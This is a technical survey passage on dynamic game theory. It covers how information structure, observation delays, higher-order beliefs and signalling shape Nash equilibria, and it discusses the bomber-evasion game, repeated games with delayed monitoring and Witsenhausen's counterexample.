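Chance moves are the other exception. In an example from Dubey and Shubik, chance takes one of two branches with probabilities 9/10 and 1/10. Agent 2 plays left in the only equilibrium, but with finer information it plays right in one of two cases, so the old equilibrium disappears. The theorem still holds if the agents' extra information is only about one another's moves, not about chance. This explains why noise in the budget game removes the open-loop equilibrium. When agent 2 sees $x = u + w$, it learns something about both $u$ and $w$, and it wants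 to use that information.

*Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games* (Dubey and Kaneko, 1983) weakens the condition on chance. For a given equilibrium to remain one when agents observe more, an agent must learn nothing new about chance in situations it could bring about by changing its own strategy, but it may learn more about chance in other situations.

Better information usually adds equilibria, and Dubey and Kaneko describe a "rapid proliferation" of them. They also identify a condition that prevents this, "no informational influence". It holds at an equilibrium if no agent, by changing its strategy alone, can change what any other agent observes. When nothing is random, the outcome of an equilibrium that meets this condition in the better informed game is also an equilibrium outcome of the less informed game.

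In one example, 500 agents each pick a number between 0 and 1, and 500 others then see only which interval of width 10 contains the total. If the equilibrium total is 145, no single agent can move it out of the interval from 140 to 150, so none can change how the observers respond. In the budget game, by contrast, agent 2 notices any change in $u$, and each slope of agent 2's rule adds an equilibrium.

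### Equivalent information, different equilibria

Two information structures can tell the agents the same things in equilibrium and still have different equilibria. Sanjari and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 picks $u$, agent 2 picks $v$, and $\omega$ is random noise. Their costs are the expected values of

$$(u + v + \omega - B)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad (u + v + \omega)^2,$$

so agent 1 wants the sum to be $B$, a positive number, and agent 2 wants it to be zero. In one version agent 2 sees $\omega + u$, and in the other it sees $\omega$. If it knows what agent 1 will do, it can compute either of these from the other.

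In the first version, agent 2 picks $v = -(\omega + u)$, so the sum is always zero. Agent 1's loss is $B^2$ whatever it does, so $u = 0$ is part of an equilibrium. In the second version, agent 2 can subtract only the $u$ it expects. Agent 1 gains by choosing a $u$ that exceeds the expected one by $B$, so no expectation can be correct and there is no equilibrium.

The conversion from one observation to the other uses agent 1's strategy, and it stops being valid as soon as agent 1 considers a different one. Sanjari and colleagues prove that when a conversion does not depend on strategies, the equilibria of the two structures correspond one to one. For conversions that do depend on strategies, they give sufficient conditions under which equilibria carry over, provided we test each decision separately:

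- each agent can recover the underlying noise from its observation once it knows the earlier actions that affected it;
- costs are smooth and convex in all actions together;
- actions depend on earlier actions in a linear way, up to constants;
- whenever one agent's action affects what another observes, the cost of one is a constant multiple of the cost of the other.

The last condition is by far the most restrictive. Teams satisfy it because their members share one cost. The condition has the same effect as $\beta = 1$ in Başar's game: each agent's reply is optimal for a multiple of the other's cost, so the reaction has no first-order effect on that cost.

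Zero-sum games satisfy this condition with a multiple of −1, and for them Sanjari and colleagues require only that the cost be convex in the minimiser's actions and concave in the maximiser's. In the earlier zero-sum example, $J = (u-1)^2 + 2uv - v^2$, if agent 2 uses the rule $v = 0.5 + s(u - 0.5)$, agent 1 picks $u = 0.5$ for every slope $s$ between about −0.41 and 2.41. Beyond those limits, agent 1's cost curves downward and there is no equilibrium with that rule. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria, all with the same path and the same costs.

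### Keeping every equilibrium

*Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero-Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums* (Feinstein, Rudloff and Zhang, 2021) keeps all the equilibria instead of selecting one. Its set value contains every list of costs, one per agent, that occurs in some equilibrium. This set is unique by definition and is empty if no equilibrium exists.

The set value satisfies a form of backward induction. To find it at an early time, we pick a later time and assign to each history up to then one cost list from the set value at that point. These lists serve as the final costs of a shorter game. The set value at the early time consists of the equilibrium costs of the shorter games for all possible assignments.

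The assignment has to depend on the history, not just the current state, even if the dynamics and costs depend only on the state. In one of Feinstein and colleagues' examples, the game moves with equal probability to one of two intermediate states, both of which lead to the same next state. The agents then play a game with two equilibria, which cost them (0, 1/4) and (1/4, 0). If strategies depend only on the current state, these are the only outcomes. But the agents can also play the first equilibrium after one intermediate state and the second after the other, which costs each of them 1/8 on average. The intermediate state serves only as a public coin toss, since it has no further effect on the game. A backward recursion restricted to strategies that depend only on the current state gives wrong answers here and in a longer version of the example. *Set Values of Dynamic Nonzero Sum Games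 and Set Valued Hamiltonians* (2024) develops the approach further in continuous time and also has to allow for dependence on the path.

The recursion also assumes that every state has positive probability whatever the agents do, so nobody can deduce the others' actions from the state. Without this assumption, Feinstein and colleagues prove only that every cost list the recursion finds belongs to the set value. The recursion may miss others, as it does in the budget game without noise. In that game, agent 2 has exactly one best reply after each $u$, so the recursion finds only the costs (0.20, 0.32), but the costs of the Nash equilibria with other slopes form a whole curve.

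## What does a delay in observation change?

A delay hides only the most recent part of what has happened, and a single agent can usually work that part out. Suppose the agent learns the state $d$ steps late, so at time $t$ it knows $x_{t-d}$ and its own actions since then. Applying the dynamics $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$ again and again gives a prediction of the present state:

$$\hat x_t = A^d x_{t-d} + \sum_{k=1}^{d} A^{k-1} B\, u_{t-k}.$$

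Without noise this prediction is exact, so the delay changes nothing. For example, the lone driver who starts 3 metres off centre and steers by −1 knows without looking that the offset is now 2 metres.

With noise, the prediction misses the disturbances of the last $d$ steps. If the lone driver doesn't notice a gust, the driver's average loss rises by half the gust's variance. The best rule is still to correct half the offset, but using the predicted offset instead of the observed one.

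### Several agents with the same late data

In a game, the sum in the formula must include every agent's recent actions, $\sum_j B^j u_{t-k}^j$, but an agent has not yet seen what the others did. It can still compute their actions if all agents receive the same late data and use known strategies without randomising. Those actions then depend only on data that everyone has, so every agent makes the same prediction.

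The prediction is right as long as nobody deviates, but after a deviation the others keep acting on a wrong prediction until the late data arrive. This changes the equilibrium even without noise. Suppose agent 2 in the budget game responds twice, with $v_1$ and then $v_2$. Agent 1 minimizes $(u-1)^2 + v_1^2 + v_2^2$, and agent 2 minimizes $(v-u)^2 + v^2$ for each response $v$. If agent 2 sees $u$ at once, it sets both responses to $u/2$ for every $u$, and agent 1 picks $u = 2/3$. If agent 2 sees $u$ one step late, it can adjust only $v_2$ to $u$, and agent 1 picks 0.8. With a delay of two steps, agent 2 can adjust neither response, and agent 1 picks 1.

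In all three cases agent 2 predicts $u$ correctly and responds with half of it. The delay removes the early reactions to a deviation. In agent $i$'s problem at step $t$, the constraints that describe the other agents' reactions start at step $t+1+d$ instead of $t+1$, so a long enough delay turns the feedback game into the open-loop game.

If the delays differ between agents, an agent may be unable to compute the others' actions at all. Suppose two people steer a car in gusty wind, and driver 1 sees the offset immediately while driver 2 sees it two steps late. Driver 1's last action responded to a gust that driver 2 has not heard about. Driver 2 can work out what driver 1 did on average, but not what driver 1 did. If driver 2 also has fresh readings of its own, driver 1 is in the same position, and each driver's action depends on a guess about the other's. (Under $n$-step delayed sharing this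 difficulty begins at $n = 2$, since with a delay of one step everybody knows all past actions.)

An agent's recent actions are also impossible to compute if the agent randomises. In some games that is exactly why it does so.

### A ship and a bomb

During the Battle of Midway, B-17 bombers attacked the Japanese carrier Hiryu from 20,000 feet and missed with every bomb. A bomb takes about a minute to fall from that height, and a ship can turn a good deal in that time. In *More on Emission Games*, Washburn (2020) believes that this incident and others like it inspired a line of game theory that began at RAND after the war. Isaacs, in *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, reduced the problem of hitting an evading ship to what seemed the simplest nontrivial case.

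A ship must move one step left or right along a row of points in each unit of time. A bombardier with one bomb watches for as long as he likes and then aims at a point. The bomb lands $n$ moves later, and the ship's captain does not know when it has been released. The captain wants to minimise the probability of a hit and the bombardier wants to maximise it, so the game is zero-sum. Its value is the hit probability that neither side can improve on by more than an arbitrarily small amount.

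With $n = 1$ the ship can be in only two places when the bomb lands. The captain can hold the hit probability to 1/2 whatever the bombardier does by tossing a fair coin before every move, and the bombardier can guarantee 1/2 whatever the captain does by choosing between the two places with a coin, so the value is 1/2. If the captain followed a rule without randomising, a bombardier who knew the rule could compute the next move and be certain to hit. Even a slight bias helps the bombardier, who can wait for it. If the captain ever moves left with probability 0.6, the bombardier aims left at that moment and hits with probability 0.6.

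With $n = 2$ the ship can end up two steps to the left, two steps to the right, or back where it was. A bombardier who picks one of the three at random hits with probability 1/3, so the value is at least 1/3. It is greater than 1/3 because the captain cannot make the three places equally likely at every moment.

To see why, suppose the captain chooses the first move with a fair coin and then continues in the same direction with probability 2/3. Each of the three places the ship can reach in two moves then has probability 1/3. If the first move is to the right, the next is to the left with probability 1/3. The place two steps to the left of the ship's new position must also have probability 1/3, so a left move now must be followed by another left move. If the ship turns left, the bombardier therefore knows its next move. The ship can then reach only two places in two moves, and one of them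 has probability at least 1/2. If the first move is biased, the same problem occurs one move sooner.

The captain has trouble spreading out the ship's position because he doesn't know the landing time, and each two-move stretch shares a move with the next. He could do it easily for one known landing time.

Washburn (1971), in *An Introduction to Evasion Games*, gives a short derivation of what the captain can achieve. Let the ship turn around with the same probability $x$ at every move. Two moves later it is

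- two steps further on with probability $(1-x)^2$;
- back where it was with probability $x$, since this happens exactly when the second of the two moves reverses the first;
- two steps behind with probability $x(1-x)$.

The bombardier will aim at the likeliest place. Raising $x$ lowers the first probability and raises the second, so the captain sets them equal:

$$x = (1-x)^2, \qquad x = \frac{3-\sqrt5}{2} \approx 0.382.$$

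The three probabilities are then 0.382, 0.382 and 0.236. The place behind the ship has the lowest probability, less than a third, because the ship has to turn and then keep its new direction to reach it.

This shows that the captain can keep the hit probability down to 0.382. Proving that the bombardier can get arbitrarily close to it is harder. Dubins did so first, in 1953, and Isaacs and Karlin found a different proof. Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* gives a third proof, which constructs the bombardier's strategy explicitly. One version of the strategy starts with the ship at point A.

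1. With probability 1/12, aim at A.
2. Otherwise wait until the ship has moved to a neighbouring point B. Aim at B with probability 1/8, and with probability 1/8 at the point two steps from B on the side away from A.
3. If the ship goes back to A, do the same there with probabilities of 1/6 each, and if it then returns to B, again with 1/6 each.
4. If the ship goes anywhere other than A or B before the bombardier has released the bomb, start again from its new position.

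These are overall probabilities, and they add up to 1. Suppose the ship goes from A to B and on to a new point. One move later it must be at one of the two points from step 2. The chance that the bombardier has released the bomb by then is 1/12 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/3, and the chance that he has aimed at the right point is 1/8, so given a release he hits with probability 3/8. The ship can also turn back to A, but then it risks the bomb from step 1. Every other path also gives a probability of at least 3/8, or 0.375.

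A bombardier who is willing to follow the ship back and forth for longer gets closer to 0.382 but never reaches it. Washburn explains that waiting a little longer before releasing the bomb always helps, but waiting forever does not. The bombardier therefore has no optimal strategy, although the captain does.

The same method works on some other maps. On a honeycomb, where three edges meet at every junction, the value is $3 - 2\sqrt2$, about 0.172, according to Ferguson. The ship can reach seven junctions in two moves, so an even spread over them would give 1/7, or 0.143. The ship's best rule is to go back along the last edge with probability 0.172 and to take each of the other two with probability 0.414.

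### Longer lags

| Moves the bomb takes | Places the ship can reach | Hit probability if all were equally likely | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | between 0.284 and 0.294 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 | between 0.2 and 0.237 |

The bounds for three moves come from Ferguson (1967), and those for four moves come from Washburn (1971). Others have since approximated the three-move game well, but in 2020 Washburn still described it as unsolved, and no solution appears to have been published by December 2026. In *On solution of some multistage game with a lag*, Morozov (2017) proposes a method for a shortened game in which the bombardier must attack by a given time.

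The problem seems hard because of how much the captain has to remember. With a delay of two moves, he only needs to know which way the ship last went. With a delay of three, he might need to know the last two moves. Ferguson found the best strategy that uses only those two moves. The ship keeps its direction with probability 0.634 if they were in the same direction and 0.732 if it has just turned. This gives the upper bound of 0.294, only slightly better than the 0.296 from keeping direction with probability 2/3 every time. Nobody has shown that Ferguson's strategy is optimal, and there is a conjecture that no strategy based on a fixed number of past moves is.

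The evidence for the conjecture comes from similar games. In one, an emitter produces 0s and 1s, a predictor secretly picks a moment, and the emitter wins if the next four symbols are 1100. Washburn reports Matula's proof that no optimal strategy for the emitter depends only on a fixed number of past symbols. The emitter can play optimally by moving at random among the four positions in the string 1100 and remembering only the current one. But the recent symbols are not always enough to identify that position, because two positions produce a 1 and two produce a 0. Ferguson and Shapley, in *Gleason's Game*, study a board game in which both agents learn of moves late, and find that no strategy with a bounded memory of past moves is optimal there either.

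In continuous time, it isn't obvious what "moving at random" should mean. In Washburn's example, a train can travel back and forth along a line up to some top speed. The weapon attacking it destroys half of the stretch the train could reach during the weapon's flight. If the driver picks a random speed and holds it for a long time, the attacker can measure it and extrapolate, but if the driver picks new speeds very often, they average out and the train hardly goes anywhere. Among strategies that reverse direction at random moments, the best makes about 2.3 turns during the flight, and the train is still hit with a probability of about 2/3, compared with 1/2 if its position were spread evenly over the stretch it could reach.

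### Late news about an average

In a large population, the others may affect an agent only through their average. A driver choosing a route, for example, cares how crowded the roads are, not who is on them. Rajabali, Malhamé and Bolouki (2026), in *Continuous Aggregative LQG Games with Delayed Discrete Observations*, study a game in which agents learn this average only at intervals and after a delay.

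There are $N$ identical agents, and each has a state that is a single number with dynamics

$$dx^i = (a x^i + b u^i)\,dt + \sigma\,dw^i,$$

where $w^i$ is noise that is independent between agents. Each agent pays $q(x^i - \Gamma \bar x)^2 + r (u^i)^2$ per unit of time, where $\bar x$ is the average state, and $h(x^i - \Gamma\bar x)^2$ at the end. With $\Gamma = 1$ agents want to follow the crowd, and with $\Gamma = -1$ they want to avoid it. An agent sees its own state continuously. It learns the average at times 0, $\Delta t$, $2\Delta t$ and so on, each time with a delay of $\Delta t$, so the news is always between $\Delta t$ and $2\Delta t$ old.

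Between announcements, each agent uses a prediction $\hat x(t)$ of the average. Finding the equilibrium rules by backward induction runs into a circularity. To predict today's average from yesterday's, an agent must know how everyone behaved in between, but backward induction has not yet reached that earlier period. Rajabali and colleagues get around this by treating the prediction at the start of each interval as a "virtual measurement". They solve backward as if somebody had measured it, and write the rules in terms of it:

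$$u^i = -\frac{b}{r}\big(p(t)\,x^i + \alpha(t)\,\hat x(t)\big).$$

The two gains come from Riccati equations, which run backward from $p(T) = h$ and $\alpha(T) = -h\Gamma$:

$$\dot p = -2ap + \frac{b^2}{r}p^2 - q, \qquad \dot\alpha = -2\Big(a - \frac{b^2}{r}p\Big)\alpha + \frac{b^2}{r}\alpha^2 + q\Gamma.$$

Once the agents know all the rules, they can compute the predictions forward in time, starting from a common guess at time 0. At each announcement, they start from the newly revealed average and apply the rules everyone has followed since the time it describes. This is the prediction formula from the start of the section, with the average action in place of the agent's own action.

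Neither Riccati equation contains $\Delta t$, so the delay affects what the agents react to but not how strongly they react. In the budget game, the delay changed agent 1's choice because agent 1 took agent 2's reaction into account. Here, no agent considers how its behaviour will change the average that others later hear about.

The equations for $\alpha$ can have no solution if agents want to overshoot the crowd by too much. Rajabali and colleagues show that a solution exists for a horizon of any length if $\Gamma \le 1 + a^2 r/(b^2 q)$.

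The most important assumption Rajabali and colleagues make is that agents ignore any private information that would break the symmetry between them. Each agent's own state makes up $1/N$ of the average, so an agent that has just felt a large disturbance knows something about the current average that the others don't. If agents used this knowledge, their predictions would differ, and each would have to predict the others' predictions. Under the assumption, an agent still uses its own state to choose its actions, but not to predict the average.

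Self-interest does not justify this restriction on behaviour, because an agent generally gains by using what it knows if everyone else follows the rule. Rajabali and colleagues call the equilibrium exact for a finite population under this assumption, but it also requires each agent to ignore its own effect on the average. A one-step version with two agents shows how that effect matters. Each agent starts at 1 and moves to a new position $z$ at a cost of $(z + \bar z)^2 + (z-1)^2$, where $\bar z$ is the average of the two new positions. If both treat $\bar z$ as given, they move to 1/3 and each has a cost of 0.889. But if one stays with 1/3, the other can lower its cost to 0.855 by moving to 0.231, because this also lowers the average. An agent's effect on the average is proportional to $1/N$, so both objections should matter little in a large population. Rajabali and colleagues expect this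 but leave the proof to future work.

The same factor governs the cost of the delay. The agents' prediction misses only the noise since the last revealed average, and averaging over $N$ agents divides the variance of that noise by $N$. The error adds $q\Gamma^2$ times its variance to each agent's running cost. In Rajabali and colleagues' simulations, where $a = b = q = r = \sigma = 1$ and $\Gamma = 0.8$, the variance for news that is $\tau$ seconds old works out (away from the end of the game) to about

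$$\frac{1 - e^{-2.83\,\tau}}{2.83\,N}.$$

This is $0.15/N$ after a fifth of a second, $0.33/N$ after one second, and never more than $0.354/N$. Old disturbances stop mattering because every agent keeps correcting its own state. The simulated penalty for 100 agents likewise rises with $\Delta t$ and then levels off. With 10 agents and $\Delta t = 2$ seconds, agents did clearly worse in the delayed game than in the same game with prompt announcements or continuous observation, but the differences shrank as the population grew.

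### When one agent knows everything the other knows

Ignoring private information is harder to justify when there are only two agents. In *Noncooperative Game in Multi-controller System under Delayed and Asymmetric Information*, Li, Qi and Ding (2026) study two agents that steer the same noisy linear system and receive sensor readings one step late. Agent 1 gets only its own readings, while agent 2 gets both agents' readings and knows both agents' past actions, so the information is nested. The paper's example is a power network in which a coordinator sends reference values to local regulators and receives nothing back.

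Since agent 2 knows everything that agent 1 knows, it can compute agent 1's estimate of the state, $\hat x_t^1$. Li and colleagues split agent 2's own estimate and action into a common part, which agent 1 can also compute, and a private part:

$$\hat x_t^2 = \hat x_t^1 + d_t, \qquad u_t^2 = \hat u_t^2 + \tilde u_t^2.$$

Here $\hat u_t^2$ is the action that agent 1 expects from agent 2, and both private parts have mean zero given what agent 1 knows. Li and colleagues look for linear rules in which $u_t^1$ and $\hat u_t^2$ are multiples of the common estimate $\hat x_t^1$, and $\tilde u_t^2$ is a multiple of $d_t$. The split is valid and turns a problem about two different estimates into two smaller problems.

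To solve the first of these, they fix the private part $\tilde u^2$ of agent 2's action and minimise agent 1's cost over both $u^1$ and the common part $\hat u^2$. But agent 2 controls $\hat u^2$ and should choose it to minimise agent 2's own cost. As a result, the formula for $\hat u^2$ contains none of agent 2's cost weights.

A one-step example without noise shows that the result need not be an equilibrium. The state is 3, both agents know it, and their costs are

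$$J^1 = (3 + u^1 + u^2)^2 + (u^1)^2 + (u^2)^2, \qquad J^2 = (3 + u^1 + u^2)^2 + (u^1)^2 + 3(u^2)^2.$$

There is no private part, so Li and colleagues' method minimises $J^1$ over both actions and gives $u^1 = u^2 = -1$. Agent 2's cost is then 5, but it could lower this to 4 by switching to $-0.5$ while agent 1 stays at $-1$. In the actual Nash equilibrium, each agent sets the derivative of its own cost with respect to its own action to zero, which gives $u^1 = -9/7$ and $u^2 = -3/7$. Agent 2 leaves most of the steering to agent 1 because $J^2$ penalises agent 2's own steering heavily.

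Agent 1's estimate has a similar problem. Li and colleagues let agent 1 predict the next state as if agent 2's private action had been zero. Zero was the best guess before agent 1's latest reading arrived, but that reading contains information about the action. If the reading is unexpectedly high, agent 2 probably already had some sign of this and has acted on it. In the extreme case where agent 1's sensor has no error and agent 2 already knew the state exactly, the reading reveals $d_t$ and therefore agent 2's private action, but the formula still sets that action to zero.

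The first error cannot show up in Li and colleagues' numerical example, because both agents have the same weights. They are therefore a team, and it makes no difference whose cost the method minimises. Their costs should also be equal, yet the reported costs are 24.5 for agent 1 and 25.2 for agent 2 even when both have the same information.

The closed form is therefore not established for agents with different costs, and neither is the conclusion Li and colleagues draw from it about the benefit of richer information. A correct derivation would need a separate condition for each agent's share of the common part, as in the coupled Riccati equations for feedback games. It would also have to account for agent 2's private actions, which move the state and so affect what agent 1 later observes.

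### Repeated games, where patience makes up for delay

Delay does much less damage when the same agents play the same game repeatedly with no known end. Cooperation in such games usually rests on the threat that once somebody defects, everyone will. A delay postpones this punishment, but agents who care enough about the future still prefer to avoid it.

*Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) studies delayed observation in a prisoners' dilemma with three agents, in which larger payoffs are better. Each agent gets 3 per period if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4, and if two defect, they get 2 each. A payoff one period later counts $\delta$ times as much, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1.

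If everybody sees a defection immediately, the defector gets 4 once and then 1 forever, instead of 3 forever. Cooperation is worthwhile if $\delta$ is at least 1/3. If one of the other two agents sees the defection a period late, the defector gets 4, then 2, then 1 forever, and the condition becomes

$$2\delta + \delta^2 \ge 1,$$

so $\delta$ must be at least 0.414. If the slower observer takes $m$ periods to start punishing, $\delta^m$ replaces $\delta^2$, and the threshold rises towards 1/2 but never exceeds it. This limit depends on at least one agent seeing each defection immediately. If it takes all of the others $m$ periods to respond, the defector collects 4 every time until then, and $\delta^m$ must be at least 1/3. The threshold is 0.577 for $m = 2$ and 0.896 for $m = 10$, and it approaches 1 as the delay grows.

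For any fixed delay, though, agents who are patient enough can still cooperate. Kinateder proves this for repeated games in general, with delays that may differ between pairs of agents. Agents can sustain every feasible list of payoffs in which each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. After a deviation, everyone carries on as planned until the slowest observer has found out. The others then punish the deviator together, and a later phase compensates those who lost by punishing. Each agent's strategy is the best one whatever it believes about the moves it has not yet seen. For agents with intermediate patience, a delay can reduce the set of sustainable outcomes.

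Agents can also deal with a delay by playing several games in alternation. If news can take up to two periods, they treat the odd-numbered periods as one game and the even-numbered ones as another. By the time either game resumes, everyone knows how its last round went. Consecutive rounds of the same game are two periods apart, so $\delta^2$ replaces $\delta$, and the threshold in the prisoners' dilemma is again 0.577. Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Games with Delays*, credit this idea to Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, who use it for delays of random but bounded length.

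Berwanger and van den Bogaard extend it to games that move between a finite number of states. By the time news arrives, the game may be in a different state, so agents cannot simply alternate. Instead, each agent keeps a record of several imaginary games without delay. At each step it continues one that is in the same state as the real game and for which all the news has arrived. The real game is then a shuffle of the imaginary ones. Every equilibrium payoff of the game without delay is also an equilibrium payoff of the game with delay, under these conditions:

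- there is an upper limit on the delay;
- all agents always know the current state, and only the news about one another's actions is late;
- an agent's overall payoff does not depend on any finite number of steps, and the payoff from a shuffle of two games lies between the payoffs from the two;
- the equilibrium payoff is the same from every starting state.

A long-run average payoff satisfies the third condition, but a discounted sum does not. The condition is important because a payoff that satisfies it does not depend on any finite number of steps, so it is unaffected by whatever a deviator gains before the others find out.

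A platoon of vehicles with slow radio links meets few of these conditions. The delayed information is about the state itself, namely the other vehicles' positions, and the costs of the first few seconds count in full. In an LQ game with a fixed last step, backward induction also rules out most of the threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games. In such a game, a delay changes which reactions are possible before the game ends, and so changes the equilibrium path.

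## Why do agents end up reasoning about one another's beliefs?

When two agents watch the same state through different noisy sensors, each has to estimate what the other will do, because neither can compute it. The other agent's action depends on its estimate of the state, which depends in turn on what it expects the first agent to do.

### Estimates of estimates

Suppose two people steer the same car, which is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane. Driver $i$ has one private reading, $y^i = x + v^i$, where $x$, $v^1$ and $v^2$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Both steer once, at the same time, and driver $i$ pays

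$$J^i = (x + u^1 + u^2)^2 + (u^i)^2.$$

Write $E^1$ for driver 1's expectation given $y^1$, and $E^2$ for driver 2's given $y^2$. Setting the derivative of driver 1's expected cost to zero gives

$$u^1 = -\tfrac12 E^1[x] - \tfrac12 E^1[u^2].$$

Driver 2's action satisfies the same equation with the numbers exchanged. Substituting it for $u^2$ brings in driver 1's estimate of driver 2's estimate, and also driver 2's expectation of $u^1$. Substituting again and again produces a series:

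$$u^1 = -\tfrac12 E^1[x] + \tfrac14 E^1E^2[x] - \tfrac18 E^1E^2E^1[x] + \dots$$

In this example we can add it up. A reading is exactly as reliable as the prior knowledge that $x$ is around 0, so $E^1[x] = y^1/2$. Driver 1 also expects driver 2's reading to be $y^1/2$, and therefore expects driver 2's estimate to be $y^1/4$. Each further level halves the number again, and the series becomes

$$u^1 = -y^1\left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} - \dots\right) = -\frac{y^1}{5}.$$

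The regress is infinite, but driver 1 can compute every level because each is a fixed multiple of $y^1$. The sensors' errors are independent, so the readings are conditionally independent given $x$, which means driver 1's reading is informative about driver 2's estimate only through $x$. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos found that the regress can also be computed this way over many steps if the unknown quantity never changes. As Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) summarise that result in *Linear-quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, each agent's belief about another's belief is a known function of its own belief, so the chain stops at the second level, and the equilibrium rules are linear in each agent's own estimate.

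A moving state is harder. Let the drivers watch for one step before they steer, while a gust $w$ of variance 1 moves the car from $x_1$ to $x_2 = x_1 + w$. Each driver now has two readings with independent errors. The standard formulas for Gaussian variables give these weights for driver 1:

| What driver 1 estimates | Weight on the first reading | Weight on the second |
|---|---|---|
| The offset $x_2$ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
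| Driver 2's estimate of $x_2$ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Driver 2's estimate of driver 1's estimate of $x_2$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The rows are no longer multiples of one another. To guess what driver 2 believes now, driver 1 has to guess what driver 2 saw earlier, and the first reading is relatively more useful for that. So the best estimate of $x_2$ alone is not enough to work out the other rows.

If each driver has two readings, those two numbers always suffice. With a hundred readings, a driver may need a hundred numbers, and in a game without a fixed end there may be no finite list that suffices. Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, credits the economist Robert Townsend with identifying this hierarchy in 1983, and Thomas Sargent with showing that it resists finite-dimensional treatment even when everything is linear and Gaussian. Control theorists had encountered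 the problem earlier in pursuit games. According to Guan and colleagues, Rhodes and Luenberger in 1969 and Willman in 1971 recognised that equilibrium strategies might need an agent's entire history of readings. Other work of the time avoided the difficulty by assuming that one agent saw the state exactly or saw nothing.

### Acting on what others will believe

A lone agent in an LQG problem can estimate the state first and then act as if the estimate were exact. This property, called separation, holds because the agent knows its own actions. If it steers one metre to the left, it also shifts its estimate by one metre, so the error in the estimate stays the same and the agent has no reason to steer in order to learn.

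Each of two agents can subtract the effect of its own actions from its readings, but not the effect of the other's actions. When agent 1's action changes agent 2's readings, agent 2 cannot tell how much of the change came from agent 1. Agent 1 therefore has a reason to choose its action partly to influence what agent 2 concludes from those readings, which is called signalling.

The budget game shows how this breaks separation. As in the version with market noise, agent 1's budget $u$ becomes $x = u + w$, but agent 2 now sees only $y = x + v$, where $v$ is independent Gaussian sensor noise. The costs are the same as before, so agent 2 replies with half its estimate of $x$. If it expects $u^*$, that reply is

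$$\tfrac12\big(u^* + g\,(y - u^*)\big), \qquad g = \frac{\text{variance of } w}{\text{variance of } w + \text{variance of } v}.$$

The number $g$ measures how far agent 2 trusts its sensor. Agent 1's action moves the average reply with slope $g/2$, so agent 1's first-order condition is $2(u^*-1) + g\,u^*/2 = 0$, and

$$u^* = \frac{4}{4+g}.$$

A perfect sensor gives the earlier answer of 0.8, a useless one gives 1, and $g = 1/2$ gives 0.889. Agent 1 estimates nothing in this game, yet its best action depends on how good agent 2's sensor is. So we cannot work out the strategies without the estimators, nor can we work out agent 2's estimator without knowing what agent 1 does. (In some games, beliefs based on common information do not depend on past strategies, and then this link disappears.)

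### Witsenhausen's problem

Signalling does not require a conflict of interest. In the problem that Witsenhausen published in 1968, two agents share one cost. A position $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Agent 1 sees it exactly and moves it by $u_1$. Agent 2 then gets a noisy reading of the new position and subtracts $u_2$:

$$x_1 = x_0 + u_1, \qquad y = x_1 + v, \qquad x_2 = x_1 - u_2,$$

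where $v$ is Gaussian with variance 1. (The subscripts count steps.) Together the agents want to minimise

$$E\big[k^2 u_1^2 + x_2^2\big].$$

Agent 1 sees everything but incurs a cost for moving, while agent 2 moves at no cost but sees poorly. If agent 2 also remembered $x_0$, agent 1 could stay put, agent 2 could subtract $x_0$, and the cost would be zero. Without that memory, agent 2's best action is its best estimate of $x_1$, and the second term of the cost is that estimate's mean squared error.

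A standard test case sets $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. Agent 1 can help by moving the position close to zero or by making it easier to estimate.

| What agent 1 does | Cost of moving | Agent 2's squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Moves the position to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the best linear rule, $x_1 = 0.958\,x_0$ | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Moves it to 5 if $x_0$ is positive and to −5 if not | 0.404 | almost 0 | 0.404 |

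The rule in the last row quantises the state, which means it replaces a continuous range of positions with a few separate values, in this case two. These are ten units apart and the sensor error is typically about one, so agent 2 can almost always tell which value it is reading. Agent 1 therefore communicates through its movement. Using more values, placed closer together, reduces movement but makes mistakes more likely. Numerical searches have found staircase-shaped rules with several steps that lower the total to about 0.167.

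Linear rules cannot do this. If $x_1 = a x_0$, the new position still has a bell-shaped distribution, and agent 2's squared error is

$$\frac{a^2\sigma^2}{1 + a^2\sigma^2}.$$

This stays close to 1 unless the spread of $x_1$ is smaller than the sensor noise, and shrinking the spread that much incurs a movement penalty of almost 1. A linear rule cannot leave gaps between the positions that agent 2 must distinguish.

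Yet the best linear pair is a Nash equilibrium. If agent 2 uses $u_2 = by$, agent 1 faces the cost $k^2(x_1 - x_0)^2 + (1-b)^2x_1^2 + b^2$, which is quadratic in $x_1$, so its best reply is linear in $x_0$. If agent 1's rule is linear, $x_1$ is Gaussian and agent 2's best estimate is linear in $y$. With $b = 0.958$ and $a = 0.958$, neither agent can improve alone. They have to change their rules together, because a staircase doesn't help if agent 2 still uses a linear rule. Checking that no agent gains by deviating alone is therefore not enough to show that a team's joint strategy is the best one.

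### Variations on the problem and its present state

Başar studied variations on Witsenhausen's problem in 2008, including zero-sum versions, where linear rules can be the solution again. We can see why by changing agent 1's aim. Agent 2 still minimises its squared error, but agent 1 now maximises $E[x_2^2 - k^2u_1^2]$. If agent 2 uses $u_2 = by$, agent 1's best reply satisfies

$$x_1 = \frac{k^2}{k^2 - (1-b)^2}\,x_0,$$

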